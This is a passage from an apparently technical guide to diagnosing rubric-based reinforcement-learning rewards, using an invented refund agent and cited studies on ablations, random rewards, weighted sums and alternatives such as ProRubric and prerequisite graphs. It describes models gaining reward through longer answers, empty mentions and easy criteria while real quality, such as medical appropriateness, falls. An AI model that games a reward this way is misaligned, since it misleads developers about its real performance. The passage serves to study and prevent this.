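Once the developers can define a behaviour exactly, a program can often count it. For the refund agent, the program can check the log to see whether the agent opened an order before making the payment, count the words in the reply, and search for a date. The developers should write the definition before comparing the checkpoints, then apply it to every attempt, including those with high scores.

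In the example, counting opened orders disproves the claim about tool use, whatever the judge decided. Counting also shows changes that the rubric can't measure. Replies have tripled in length, but the score for length has hardly changed because nearly all replies are still under 120 words.

A program counts only what its definition covers. A search for calendar dates will miss "by the end of the week", and a search for the word "refund" will also match replies that refuse one. More importantly, two measures can rise together without one causing the other. Training may both lengthen replies and raise the courtesy score even if length has no effect on the judge.

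### Editing one behaviour and grading again

The developers can test the connection by changing the behaviour in existing transcripts and having the judge score them again. They could take 100 late attempts and delete only the sentence about checking the order, leaving the rest of each transcript, including the log, unchanged. Suppose the judge credits the agent with opening the order first in 74 of the original attempts and 51 of the edited ones. That sentence would then account for 23 points of the 24-point rise.

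The developers can adapt the halo test described earlier to examine the gain in completeness. If padding early replies to 90 words with polite but uninformative sentences leaves their completeness score at 0.50, the late replies probably scored higher because they gave more information.

Both tests need controls. Judging the unedited transcripts again shows how many verdicts change by chance. Deleting a different sentence, such as the thanks at the end, shows whether the judge marks down replies with any sentence missing.

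Actions are harder to edit than text. If the developers delete the step in which the agent opens the order, the rest of the log may stop making sense, because the agent later uses a price it never looked up. It is better to return to that step, block or force the action, and let the agent continue from there. The developers can also instruct the early checkpoint to act like the late one, for example by describing what it has checked, and see how much of the gain appears without further training.

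These experiments show which behaviour earns the points, but not why the agent started doing it. The agent may explain its checks because the judge rewarded explanations when scoring tool use, or because the judge rewarded longer replies when scoring courtesy and completeness, and the explanations came with the added length.

### Training again with a dimension switched off

To find out, the developers can retrain the same starting model with the weight on completeness set to zero, while still scoring completeness during evaluation. If the share of replies with a date still rises from 40% to 65%, other parts of the reward were enough to produce most of the change.

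Loye, Su and colleagues (2026), in *RUBAS*, ran this experiment on an agent-safety rubric with four dimensions:

- *Tool-use safety* covers whether the agent calls the right tools, in a safe order, and avoids forbidden ones.
- *Argument safety* covers what the agent passes to those tools, such as passwords or excessive amounts.
- *Response safety* covers the final message to the user.
- *Helpfulness* covers whether the agent completes legitimate tasks.

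A language model judges whether the agent refused a request, and programs check every other criterion. Each dimension's score runs from −1 to 1, and the total is a weighted average of these scores. The weights depend on the kind of task. Helpfulness has a weight of 0 on harmful tasks and 3 on ordinary ones, while tool-use safety has a weight of 3 on harmful tasks and 0.5 on ordinary ones.

The training set had 2,353 invented tasks, 2,000 of them harmful. Training with GRPO reduced the average risk score of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, from 52.7% to 15.9% across four safety benchmarks. The model's score on a test of ordinary tool use also fell, from 83.7% to 79.5%. The average risk score fell from 54.8% to 24.8% for the larger Qwen3-14B and from 37.1% to 28.2% for GLM-4.7-Flash.

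The researchers then retrained with each dimension removed in turn. The table gives safety as 100% minus the risk score, and the figures match those for Qwen3-8B:

| Reward | Safety (%) | Ordinary tool use (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 47.3 | 83.7 |
| All four dimensions | 84.1 | 79.5 |
| Without response safety | 72.1 | nearly unchanged |
| Without tool-use safety | 78.4 | nearly unchanged |
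| Without argument safety | 90.3 | 75.7 |
| Without helpfulness | slightly higher | 77.4 |

Removing the argument safety dimension raised the agent's safety score by 6.2 points, an effect that its name and weight would not have predicted. Loye and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off in which the dimension helps the agent use tools reliably but somewhat lowers its safety score. Perhaps the agent called fewer tools without the dimension, which would make it safer but less useful. Comparing the number of tool calls with and without the dimension would test this.

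The effects also don't add up to the gain. Training with all four dimensions improved safety by 36.8 points, but removing response safety reduced the gain by only 12.0 points, and removing tool-use safety by only 5.7. Most of the improvement therefore remains when any one dimension is removed. Overlap between the dimensions is a likely reason. An agent that refuses a harmful request without calling any tools can satisfy the criteria for tool use, arguments and the final response. If one of these dimensions is removed, the others still reward the refusal. A small effect from removing a dimension therefore doesn't mean that the agent learned little from that dimension.

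To measure the overlap, developers would need to remove dimensions in combination. Four dimensions have 16 combinations, and the Shapley calculation used earlier for pass-all rates could divide the gain among the dimensions. Each value would now come from a separately trained model, so the shares would describe effects of the reward. But 16 training runs, each repeated with several seeds, would be expensive.

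Removing a dimension can also strengthen the effect of the remaining ones, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the scores in a group. Suppose four attempts by the refund agent cover every combination of a complete or incomplete reply and a tidy or untidy one, with 0.20 for completeness and 0.10 for tidiness. The totals are 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 and 0, with a standard deviation of 0.112, so a tidy reply's advantage is about 0.9 higher than that of an equally complete but untidy one. Without completeness, the totals are 0.10, 0, 0.10 and 0, the standard deviation falls to 0.05, and the difference grows to 2.0. Training without completeness therefore pushes the agent towards tidiness more than twice as hard. If its replies become tidier, the developers can't conclude that rewarding completeness had been making them untidy.

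Differences between training runs add further uncertainty. Loye and colleagues describe using extra seeds only to check runs whose output had broken down. The 12-point effect of response safety is probably too large to be due to the choice of seed, but the 2.1-point fall in tool use without helpfulness could be.

### Rewards that carry no information

A run with one dimension switched off still rewards the agent for good work on the others. For a stricter comparison, developers can give the agent rewards that have nothing to do with quality. If scores rise just as much, the gain can't be due to what the rubric rewards.

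Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, tried this on mathematics. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO, using several rewards, and tested it on the 500 problems in MATH-500, of which it solved 49.4% before training.

| The reward went to | Gain (points) |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | +29.1 |
| Answers matching the model's own most common answer | +27.1 |
| Answers matching a label known to be wrong | +24.1 |
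| Answers chosen by coin toss | +21.4 |
| Answers placed in the requested box | +13.8 |

Rewarding answers by coin toss produced almost three quarters of the 29.1-point gain from correct rewards. Someone who had seen only the run with correct rewards would naturally have credited the whole gain to the model learning which answers were right.

The result depends heavily on the model and the test. Llama and OLMo models generally improved little or got worse when trained with rewards unrelated to correctness. On AIME 2025, a competition held after the models' training data ends, correct rewards clearly did better, and the other rewards changed Qwen's score by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

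The size of a gain also depends on the starting score. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the scores in several reinforcement-learning papers, including Shao and colleagues', with official or standardised results for the same models, and found discrepancies. They argue that a trained model should at least beat the original model with a few worked examples in its prompt. Shao and colleagues found that Qwen's starting score was very sensitive to the prompt, and that even irrelevant placeholder text could raise it considerably. A better prompt might therefore have produced part of the gain without training.

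### Which behaviour changed

Shao and colleagues noticed that Qwen2.5-Math-7B often answered by writing a Python program and then predicting its output, although it could not run the code. They call this *code reasoning* and counted it by searching for the word "python". Before training, 65% of answers contained the word. The model got 60.9% of those right, but only 28.0% of the rest. After training on random rewards, 95.6% of answers contained it.

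To see how much this switch mattered, they sorted the problems by whether the model used code before and after training. Problems on which it switched from words to code accounted for 58.3% of the gain, averaged over the different rewards. Like a contribution, this figure shows only where the gain occurred. The model could have improved on those problems for a reason other than the switch.

A rough calculation suggests that it did. If the share of code answers rose to 95.6% and the accuracy of each method stayed the same, overall accuracy would be 0.956 × 60.9 + 0.044 × 28.0 = 59.5%. That is a gain of 10 points, less than half of the 21.4 that random rewards produced. The calculation assumes that the problems the model previously answered in words are no easier or harder to solve with code than the others.

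The researchers therefore changed the behaviour directly. Making the untrained model begin each answer with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15.0 points. The same sentence lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's score by 21.6 points, so code reasoning helps only a model that is good at it. They also trained Qwen with rewards it could earn only for answers without Python. The format reward then stopped working. Rewarding wrong answers still helped as much as before on MATH-500, but less on harder problems. Code reasoning seems to explain a good part of the gain with some rewards, but it can't be the only useful change. Shao and colleagues mention less repetitive answers as another.

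### The dispute over the cause

Researchers still dispute why a random reward should change behaviour in any particular direction. Under GRPO, random rewards raise each answer's probability as often as they lower it, so the effects should cancel out on average. In the first version of their paper, Shao and colleagues suggested that a safeguard called *clipping* breaks this symmetry, but they left the exact mechanism for future work. In the abstract of their February 2026 revision, they give clipping as the explanation.

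Clipping limits how much one update can raise a token's probability, typically to 1.2 times its old value. A token with a probability of 0.5 can gain 0.1, while one with a probability of 0.01 can gain only 0.002. This could favour whatever the model already tends to do, which for Qwen2.5-Math-7B includes writing code. When Shao and colleagues turned clipping off, random rewards no longer produced a reliable gain, although some runs improved by chance.

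Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, repeated the experiment and found nearly the opposite. The model often improved without clipping and sometimes got worse with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculate that the main training signal was at least 17 times larger than the correction from clipping. The experiment is better evidence than the calculation, because with random rewards the main signal averages out to zero over many updates, while clipping always pushes the model in the same direction, so even a small correction could accumulate.

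Chen and colleagues propose that strong models benefit because random rewards do them less damage. If $n_c$ of the $G$ answers in a group are correct, the expected loss of useful signal is

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta] = \frac{n_c\,(G-n_c)}{G}$$

With 16 answers, the expression equals 4 when 8 are correct and 1.75 when 14 are. But it also equals the entire signal that correct rewards would have provided. It can help explain why strong models are more stable under random rewards, but it doesn't identify anything that would improve them.

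Their experiments show that the effect isn't confined to Qwen's math models. A Llama model that had been trained on the output of a stronger reasoning model improved from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps of training with random rewards and no clipping. Its training then became unstable and its score collapsed.

Memorised test questions are another possible cause. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On a benchmark without this problem, only correct rewards gave stable gains. The review leaves the question open because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings.

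The newest reply uses synthetic problems, so memorised questions are an unlikely explanation. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared two checkpoints of OLMo-2, an open model. One came from the end of the main stage of its initial training, and the other from soon after the start of the next stage, which uses more carefully chosen text. They trained both on the same stored answers with the same random rewards. When the later checkpoint had written the answers, it gained 13.7 points on average over 16 runs, while the earlier one gained 2.9. The starting model must therefore matter in ways that the quality of the answers and the rewards can't explain.

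The prompt matters too. Mao and colleagues replaced the mathematical questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning. Accuracy in the best of 32 runs still rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they removed the instruction as well, accuracy never rose above 23%. The training data contained no real questions in either case, so the instruction alone must have prompted behaviour that training could then reinforce by chance.

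### A random-reward run for the refund agent

Mao and colleagues' results also show why one random-reward run isn't enough. When the later checkpoint trained on the earlier one's answers, it gained only 4.5 points on average, but in one run it rose from 13.5% to 80.0%. If the refund agent's developers tried a single seed, they could see no effect or a very large one. They should compare averages over several seeds, because picking the best run requires knowing which answers are correct.

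A simple way to make the rewards uninformative is to shuffle the total scores among the attempts in each group. The rewards keep the same average and spread but no longer depend on what the agent did. If completeness rises by 0.30 with the real scores and by an average of 0.05 with shuffled ones, most of the gain depends on the information in the rubric. If it rises by 0.30 in both cases, the improvement is still real, but the rubric's content didn't cause it.

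The difference between the two runs doesn't exactly measure what the model learned from the rubric, because informative rewards can redirect a change that random rewards would also have started. In the mathematics experiments, correct rewards first increased code reasoning and then reduced it as the model got better at reasoning in words.

The developers can also shuffle the completeness scores and leave the other four dimensions intact. This removes the information about completeness while keeping most of the variation those scores add to the total, so it avoids the stronger push towards tidiness that comes from setting the weight to zero. But the shuffled scores add noise to every update and may slow learning on the other dimensions.

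## What a weighted total hides and what it pays for

The refund agent's late checkpoint writes complete, tidy replies but often gets the refund wrong. Its total is 0.63. Another invented checkpoint usually gets the refund right but writes poor replies, and its total is also 0.63:

| Dimension | Weight | Late checkpoint | Other checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.80 |
| Policy compliance | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
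| Tool use | 0.15 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Completeness | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Format and tone | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| **Total** | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.63 |

Most shops would rather have the second agent, but a developer who sees only the totals has no reason to prefer either.

Single attempts can tie as well. The ten criteria allow 1,024 combinations of passes and failures but only 39 different totals, and twelve of the combinations give 0.80. In one, the agent skips the identity check and leaves out the arrival date. In another, it pays without opening the order, makes needless calls to the payment system and is rude to the customer. GRPO compares attempts by their totals, so it treats these two as equally good. Bhattarai and colleagues acknowledge that different sets of criterion scores can add up to the same total.

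### How much the ranking depends on the weights

A small change to the weights would break the tie. Moving 0.05 of weight from format and tone to outcome gives the second checkpoint 0.66 and the late one 0.60. Moving 0.05 in the other direction swaps these scores.

The late checkpoint's lead over the early one would survive much larger changes in the weights. Policy compliance is the only dimension that fell during training. If the developers raised its weight and shrank the other four in proportion, the two checkpoints would tie only when compliance's weight reached 0.60, three times its present value. If every dimension had risen, no positive weights could have reversed the result. Reporting the break-even weight shows readers how much a result depends on priorities they may not share.

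A small change in weights can also reverse a published ranking. On FinFIRST's financial research questions, Kimi-K3 leads GLM-5.3 by 0.22 points. Raising the weight of source verification from 17% to 20%, and reducing the other two groups' weights proportionally, would put GLM-5.3 ahead.

### Stated weight and actual influence

A dimension's influence on training depends on its weight and on how much the attempts in a group differ on that dimension, because GRPO learns only from differences within the group.

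Suppose a simpler rubric has two dimensions, outcome with a weight of 0.8 and format with a weight of 0.2. Within a group of attempts, outcome scores have a standard deviation of 0.05 and format scores one of 0.40, and the two are uncorrelated. The variance of the reward is then

$$\mathrm{Var}(r) = (0.8 \times 0.05)^2 + (0.2 \times 0.40)^2 = 0.0016 + 0.0064 = 0.0080$$

Format has 20% of the weight but accounts for 80% of the variance. An attempt one standard deviation above average on format and average on outcome gets an advantage of about 0.9, compared with about 0.45 if the two dimensions are swapped. Outcome would need a weight of 0.89 for the two to have equal influence.

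When dimensions are correlated, the developer can calculate the share of dimension $d$ as

$$\frac{w_d\,\mathrm{Cov}(S_d, r)}{\mathrm{Var}(r)}$$

These shares still add up to 1, although one can be negative. The logged scores of each attempt are all the calculation needs.

*Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally* (Tyagi, Guo et al., 2026) measured how often important criteria have no influence. Two untrained models each answered 1,300 prompts many times, some from HealthBench and some from the paper's own dataset of questions about images. A criterion that every attempt passes, or that every attempt fails, adds the same amount to every reward and cancels out of the advantage. Between 17% and 26% of the criteria were passed every time, and 20–33% were failed every time. Together, these criteria held 45–51% of the weight within their categories. The weights people assigned were essentially uncorrelated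 with how much the attempts varied, and about half of the most heavily weighted criteria had no variation.

If all attempts score the same on a criterion, their scores may start to vary later in training, when the agent first meets the criterion or starts to fail it. But the agent can't learn anything from a high weight on "the refund equals the price the customer paid" while all its attempts get the amount wrong. If the outcome score then hardly moves, that doesn't show that the agent can't learn the task, because the reward may have contained no information about it.

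Tyagi and colleagues' remedy, POW3R, adjusts the weights during training. After each pass through the data, it raises the weight of criteria on which the attempts differed and lowers the weight of the others in the same category, keeping each weight between 0.67 and 1.5 times its original value. Each category's total weight stays the same. On difficult HealthBench prompts, Qwen3-4B scored 28.0% before training, 29.6% after training with fixed weights and 32.7% with POW3R. Giving every category equal weight alone raised the score to 30.5%, which accounts for part of POW3R's gain.

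POW3R makes training more efficient, but it doesn't make each criterion's influence match its stated weight. Suppose two criteria in one category have equal weights, and attempts pass one 50% of the time and the other 95%. The first already has 2.3 times the influence of the second because its results vary more. POW3R increases that ratio to about 3.4 once its adjustments settle.

*V-Rubrics* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) does bring each criterion's influence closer to its weight. The method trains a model to answer questions about images, and it standardises each criterion's scores within the group before multiplying by the weight and adding. In the example with outcome weighted 0.8 and format 0.2, an attempt one standard deviation better on outcome would then receive four times as much credit as an attempt one standard deviation better on format. But dividing by a small standard deviation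 also magnifies noise. If one attempt out of 16 passes a criterion, perhaps because of a judging error, its standardised score is 3.9. *V-Rubrics* reports that the full method beats training on a single total. However, the full method also directs each criterion's credit to the part of the answer before the supporting evidence ends, so that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of standardising.

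### Compensation

A weighted total also allows *compensation*, where an agent makes up for failing one criterion by meeting others. For the refund agent, paying the customer the right amount is worth 0.175, and stating the amount and arrival date in the reply is worth 0.20. An agent that pays the wrong amount but does everything else right scores 0.825, while one whose only failure is leaving the amount and date out of its reply scores 0.80.

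This affects what the agent learns. Let $p_j$ be the probability that the agent meets criterion $j$. The expected total is

$$\mathbb{E}[r] = \sum_j w_j p_j$$

Raising $p_j$ by 0.1 always adds $0.1\,w_j$, however easy or hard that is for the agent. In the invented breakdown, courtesy has a weight of only 0.05, but the share of courteous replies rose from 20% to 92%, which added 0.036 to the total. The share of refunds paid in the right amount would have to rise by 21 percentage points to add as much. The agent could probably learn the courteous phrases much sooner.

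*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* gives the medical equivalent. A correct decision about whether a patient needs emergency care can earn the same number of points as a reminder to drink water, even though the decision takes clinical reasoning and the model can produce the reminder with almost no effort. This argument concerns what the reward favours and doesn't prove that training will lead the model to the easy points, so the researchers tested whether it does.

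### The ProRubric experiment

They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO for 300 steps on medical questions, using a weighted sum of 20 to 30 criteria for most questions as the reward. Doubao-mini, a model from ByteDance, judged the answers during training. The researchers then measured two things on HealthBench, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge:

- *Rubric coverage* is the score on the criteria that physicians wrote for each particular conversation. These resemble the training criteria, and coverage is close to the score that most studies report.
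- *Appropriateness* is the score on the physicians' consensus criteria, such as stating an emergency referral clearly, which training never rewarded.

Averaged over three training seeds, coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1 and appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The average answer grew from about 3,000 characters to 11,700. When asked about a baby with a fever, the trained model wrote 10,900 characters and failed both physician criteria for the case. One of those criteria requires that the answer not bury the referral in text.

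In a repeat of the experiment, appropriateness fell early, from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 steps. The larger Qwen3-8B showed the same pattern, with appropriateness falling from 62.5 to 29.5.

The measured drop in appropriateness depends heavily on the judge. Doubao-lite, from the same family as the training judge, recorded an 8.2-point loss in appropriateness instead of 28.1, and a 17.7-point gain in coverage instead of 5.5. A developer who evaluates with a judge from the same family as the training judge may therefore see a large benefit and miss most of the harm.

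The proposed remedy, ProRubric, groups the criteria and scores each group as a whole. Before training, a language model sorts each question's criteria into two to five dimensions that follow the stages of a medical consultation. It rewrites each group as a short description and adds a *failure clause*, which names an error, such as delaying urgent care, that makes the answer fail that dimension regardless of what else it contains. During training, the judge gives each dimension one verdict, and the answer earns the dimension's full weight or nothing. For a patient with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, ProRubric turns 32 criteria into four dimensions.

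If $q_i$ is 1 when the answer complies with criterion $i$ and 0 otherwise, the idea behind the reward is

$$\tilde r = \frac{\sum_k \tilde w_k \prod_{i \in I_k} q_i}{\sum_k \tilde w_k}$$

where $I_k$ is the set of criteria in dimension $k$ and $\tilde w_k$ is the sum of their weights, ignoring minus signs. The product is 1 only if the answer complies with every criterion in the dimension.

Under this rule, how much a criterion adds to the score depends on whether the agent also meets the other criteria in its dimension. In the refund rubric, the outcome dimension would score 0.35 when the amount is right and the order shows exactly one refund, and zero otherwise. If the agent issues exactly one refund 90% of the time, regardless of whether the amount is right, getting the amount right adds 0.35 × 0.9 = 0.315 on average. If that rate is 20%, it adds 0.07 on average. With the ordinary sum,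 it always adds 0.175.

### Testing a reward before training

The researchers also looked for compensation before any training took place. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how each reward changed, in points out of 100:

| Edit to the answer | Weighted sum | Same criteria, grouped | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name an item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
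| Name only the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −3.8 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase the answer | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

The middle column groups the original criteria as ProRubric does but leaves their wording unchanged and adds no failure clauses.

Under the weighted sum, an answer that dropped its key advice and added an empty mention of some item could score about six points higher. An answer could also recommend an unnecessary, dangerous test without losing points. Grouping the criteria stopped empty mentions from earning points, and the failure clauses imposed a large penalty for the unnecessary test.

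Under ProRubric, deleting the key advice lowered the score much less, by only 2.2 points, the same amount that an empty mention added. One likely reason is that the untrained model's answers already failed many dimensions, and deleting advice from a failed dimension doesn't lower the score.

Most developers have the resources to run this test. The refund agent's developers could take 100 early transcripts and measure how the reward changes when they change the payment record to a wrong amount, remove the identity check from the log, or add an apology. If the apology raises the reward more than the wrong amount lowers it, they know before training that the agent can get a higher reward by apologizing and recording a wrong amount than by recording the right amount without an apology.

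### Which part of the change mattered

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with many variants of the reward, using three seeds for each:

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, shorter answers | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, new weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, judged as one list | 36.7 | 34.9 |
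| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric with partial credit | 36.3 | 35.1 |
| ProRubric with a single dimension | 36.9 | 33.5 |

Length doesn't explain the collapse. Halving the limit on answer length made the answers 42% shorter but hardly changed their appropriateness.

Reweighting the criteria didn't help either. Critical criteria counted three times as much, formatting and duplicate criteria counted for zero, and the model lost points for recommending a needless test. But only 13.5% of the criteria were labeled critical. If all the criteria originally had similar weights, the new weights would give the critical ones about 38% of the available points, and the model could still earn the other 62% without meeting any of them.

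Grouping the criteria recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points lost. The questions, the wording of the criteria and the training method stayed the same, so this is the best evidence that the sum itself caused part of the loss. Results varied considerably between seeds (31.9, 33.9 and 38.8), but even the lowest was higher than the best result for the weighted sum, 28.4.

All-or-nothing dimensions don't seem essential, because giving partial credit on each dimension worked about as well. Asking the judge for one rating of the whole list also matched ProRubric. None of these versions scores each criterion separately and then adds up the results.

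Adding one general criterion that the answer should stay within scope and suit the user to the ordinary sum raised appropriateness to 34.2. This increase also fits the rival explanation that the original rubrics were incomplete.

### The limits of the result

ProRubric reduces the harm but leaves the model well below its starting point of 54.1. The model's answers still average 9,800 characters, more than three times the original length. Because the reward remains a sum across dimensions, the model can still make up for failing one by passing another, and it is still rewarded for adding material.

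Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, did better in medicine. Each example was the answer that scored best out of six on the rubrics, and the resulting model reached 66.3 for appropriateness, with about the same coverage as ProRubric. The rubrics were therefore useful for choosing good answers, even though optimising their sum did damage. But fine-tuning caused larger losses elsewhere, including a drop of 5.7 points on MedQA, a multiple-choice medical test.

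The explanation is also weaker outside medicine. The researchers compared subjects using four general criteria, including whether an answer avoids repetition and adapts to the user. On this measure, training on the sum lowered scores by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised them by 16.0 in writing. The researchers don't know why writing improved. In science, grouping the original criteria or judging them as one list recovered at most 3.2 points, compared with 7.5 for ProRubric, so changing the aggregation without rewriting the criteria was not enough.

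Finally, DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged these answers, not a clinician. On answers that physicians had already labelled, it agreed with the physicians nearly as well as they agreed with one another (0.62 against 0.65 on a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect). It was weakest on complex answers, at 0.45 against 0.57. DeepSeek-V4-Pro also wrote ProRubric's dimensions, which might have favoured ProRubric in the evaluation, but dimensions written by a different model gave a similar result.

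### Other ways to combine the verdicts

Training can favour either of the refund agent's two attempts above, depending on the choice of rule. One attempt refunds the wrong amount but is otherwise perfect, and the other's only fault is that its reply omits both the amount and the date.

| Rule | Wrong amount | Uninformative reply |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.825 | 0.80 |
| All-or-nothing dimensions | 0.65 | 0.80 |
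| Veto for a wrong amount | 0 | 0.80 |
| Prerequisite graph | 0.665 | 0.80 |
| All ten criteria required | 0 | 0 |

Only the weighted sum ranks the wrong payment first here, but all-or-nothing dimensions can do the same when an attempt has small faults in several dimensions. If the agent pays correctly but leaves out the date, is discourteous and makes one needless call to the payment system, it gets no credit on three dimensions and scores 0.55, less than the 0.65 for paying the wrong amount.

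**One overall rating.** Gunjal and colleagues call the weighted sum *explicit aggregation* and a single overall rating from the judge *implicit aggregation*. The single rating gave the best results overall, while fixed weights were harder to tune but easier to control and interpret. The ProRubric experiment suggests the same.

However, a single rating can't be broken down. If the developers score every criterion separately at both checkpoints, each criterion's contribution will describe the evaluation score, not the reward.

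**Vetoes.** Tian and colleagues cancel all credit, both for the answer and for the positive criteria, when the judge confirms a serious error, such as describing something that isn't in the image. Good work elsewhere can't make up for the error, so a veto suits requirements such as checking a customer's identity before paying.

A veto also makes judging errors much more harmful. Suppose the judge wrongly reports a violation in 5% of clean attempts. Those attempts would each lose 0.10 points under a penalty of that size, but their entire score under a veto. In a group of 16 clean attempts, there is a 56% chance that at least one is wrongly vetoed. Vetoes therefore work best for requirements that a program can check.

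**Prerequisite graphs.** Some criteria deserve credit only if another criterion holds. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines *false credit propagation* as counting a criterion towards the reward when the condition that justifies it is absent. This differs from a judge's mistake. The judge may be right that the reply names an amount, but that is of little use if the payment was wrong. Penalties can have conditions too. An answer should lose points for omitting a medical disclaimer only if it gives medical advice.

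For each question, Lv and colleagues use a language model to draw a graph that links each condition to the criteria that depend on it. The judge's score $p_i$ for criterion $i$ then becomes

$$\hat q_i = p_i \prod_{j \in \mathrm{Pa}(i)} \big(\hat q_j + (1-\hat q_j)\,\lambda_{ji}\big)$$

where $\mathrm{Pa}(i)$ is the set of conditions for criterion $i$, and $\lambda_{ji}$ is the share of credit that survives when condition $j$ fails. This share is 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one and 0 for a condition that decides whether the criterion applies at all. In the table above, paying the right amount is a strong prerequisite for both completeness criteria. The wrong payment therefore reduces completeness from 0.20 to 0.04.

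Lv and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with this reward and tested it on medical, legal and writing tasks. The model averaged 72.6, compared with 66.4 when trained with a weighted sum. Training with a hard version of the reward, in which a failed condition removes all the credit, gave 64.0. On a part of HealthBench, a graph with randomly rearranged links did slightly worse than no graph, so it matters what the links connect.

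The researchers got more than half of the improvement without a graph. They wrote each condition into the text of the criterion and used an ordinary sum, which gave an average score of 69.9. For the refund agent, this would mean changing "the reply states the amount" to "the payment was correct and the reply states its amount".

The graph can also withhold credit that an answer deserves. When the judge passed both a condition and the criterion that depended on it, the dependent criterion kept only 27% of its credit on average, and 19% under the hard rule. On a smaller set of cases labelled by people, the figures were 65% and 23%. People found 92% of 180 sampled links valid but didn't check how many links the graph had missed.

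*Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (Lan, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) introduces ARL-RR, a method that rewards one dimension at a time instead of adding them all together. It rewards only completeness in one pass through the training data, only accuracy in the next, and so on through HealthBench's five axes. Within each axis, the reward is still a weighted sum.

They trained on 4,000 HealthBench conversations and tested on another 1,000, with five seeds. Alternating between axes scored higher than the ordinary sum at all four model sizes, by 0.011 to 0.026 on a 0-to-1 scale. For Qwen3-4B, the score rose from 0.690 to 0.716. Choosing each axis after a short trial of all five raised the score to as much as 0.746, but took up to about 30% more training time. Each axis was chosen exactly three times over 15 passes, so the improvement can only come from the order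 of the axes.

Lan and colleagues attribute the benefit to variance. Rewards for a single axis varied more between attempts (0.16 to 0.20) than the total did (0.10), and they argue that low variance weakens the training signal. This explanation is doubtful for GRPO, which divides by the group's standard deviation. An attempt one standard deviation above average gets the same advantage whether the variance is 0.10 or 0.20. Some of the total's lower variance is also desirable, because adding criteria averages out some of the judge's random errors.

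ARL-RR prevents the model from making up for poor accuracy with completeness during a pass that rewards only accuracy, but nothing stops the next pass from undoing the gain in accuracy. The evaluation used HealthBench's own rubrics, so it doesn't show whether the method avoids the kind of loss ProRubric found with held-out criteria.

Alternating does help explain a gain in one way. If completeness improves during a pass that rewards only accuracy, the reward for completeness didn't directly produce that improvement. The improvement could still depend on an earlier pass, so this is weaker evidence than a separate training run that never rewards completeness.

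### The case for keeping a sum

The main argument for a sum is that it rewards partial success. Early in training, an agent rarely gets everything right, and a pass-or-fail reward gives a nearly perfect attempt the same score as a useless one. Bhattarai and colleagues make this point by comparing the two levels of a pass-or-fail reward with the many levels that a sum of several criteria can have.

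Tyagi and colleagues trained six models with a reward of 1 for meeting every required criterion, or for a perfect HealthBench score, and 0 otherwise. All six ended within 0.2 points of their untrained scores. Using the weighted sum as the reward instead improved all six by 1.1 to 4.5 points.

This is probably because most groups contained no success. Before training, Qwen3-4B scored perfectly on 4.2% of the HealthBench test prompts. If each attempt had a 4.2% chance of success, half of all groups of 16 would have no success and therefore no training signal. In practice, successes will cluster on the easier prompts, so even more groups will have no signal. ProRubric had a milder version of this problem when it merged all the criteria into a single dimension, which left about two thirds of groups with the same reward for every attempt.

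Strict rules are also more sensitive to judging errors. If the judge wrongly fails 5% of the criteria that an attempt meets, and its errors are independent, a perfect attempt by the refund agent averages 0.95 with a weighted sum but has only a 60% chance of passing all ten criteria.

Sometimes compensation is reasonable. A shop may accept a slightly long reply if it answers the customer's question. The purpose of a research report may be to cover many points, and on ResearchQA, which scores such coverage, Qwen3-4B did slightly better when trained on the sum than with ProRubric (62.9 against 61.1). A sum also gives each dimension an exact contribution, while vetoes and all-or-nothing dimensions require the Shapley calculation to divide credit among criteria.

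But rewarding the weighted total may not be the best way to raise it. HealthBench's official score is a weighted sum, and both ProRubric and Lv and colleagues' graph produced higher HealthBench scores than training on a weighted sum did.

The refund agent's developers could combine the two approaches by requiring the correct amount and the identity check before giving any reward, and using a weighted sum for everything else. Suppose the early agent pays the right amount in 40% of attempts and checks identity in 75%, and the two are independent. It would then meet both requirements in 30% of attempts, and 94% of groups of eight attempts would contain at least one such attempt. If it met both in 2% of attempts, only 15% of groups would contain one, and it would make more sense to start with a weighted sum and add the requirements later in training.

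## When a dimension rewards a proxy

The refund rubric includes the criterion "the reply says when the money will arrive" because the shop wants customers to know when to expect their money. The criterion is a *proxy*, a measured quantity that stands in for the outcome we want. Training can raise the score on a proxy without improving the outcome, and this can happen in two ways.

One is the false credit described earlier, as when a lenient judge accepts "very soon" as a date.

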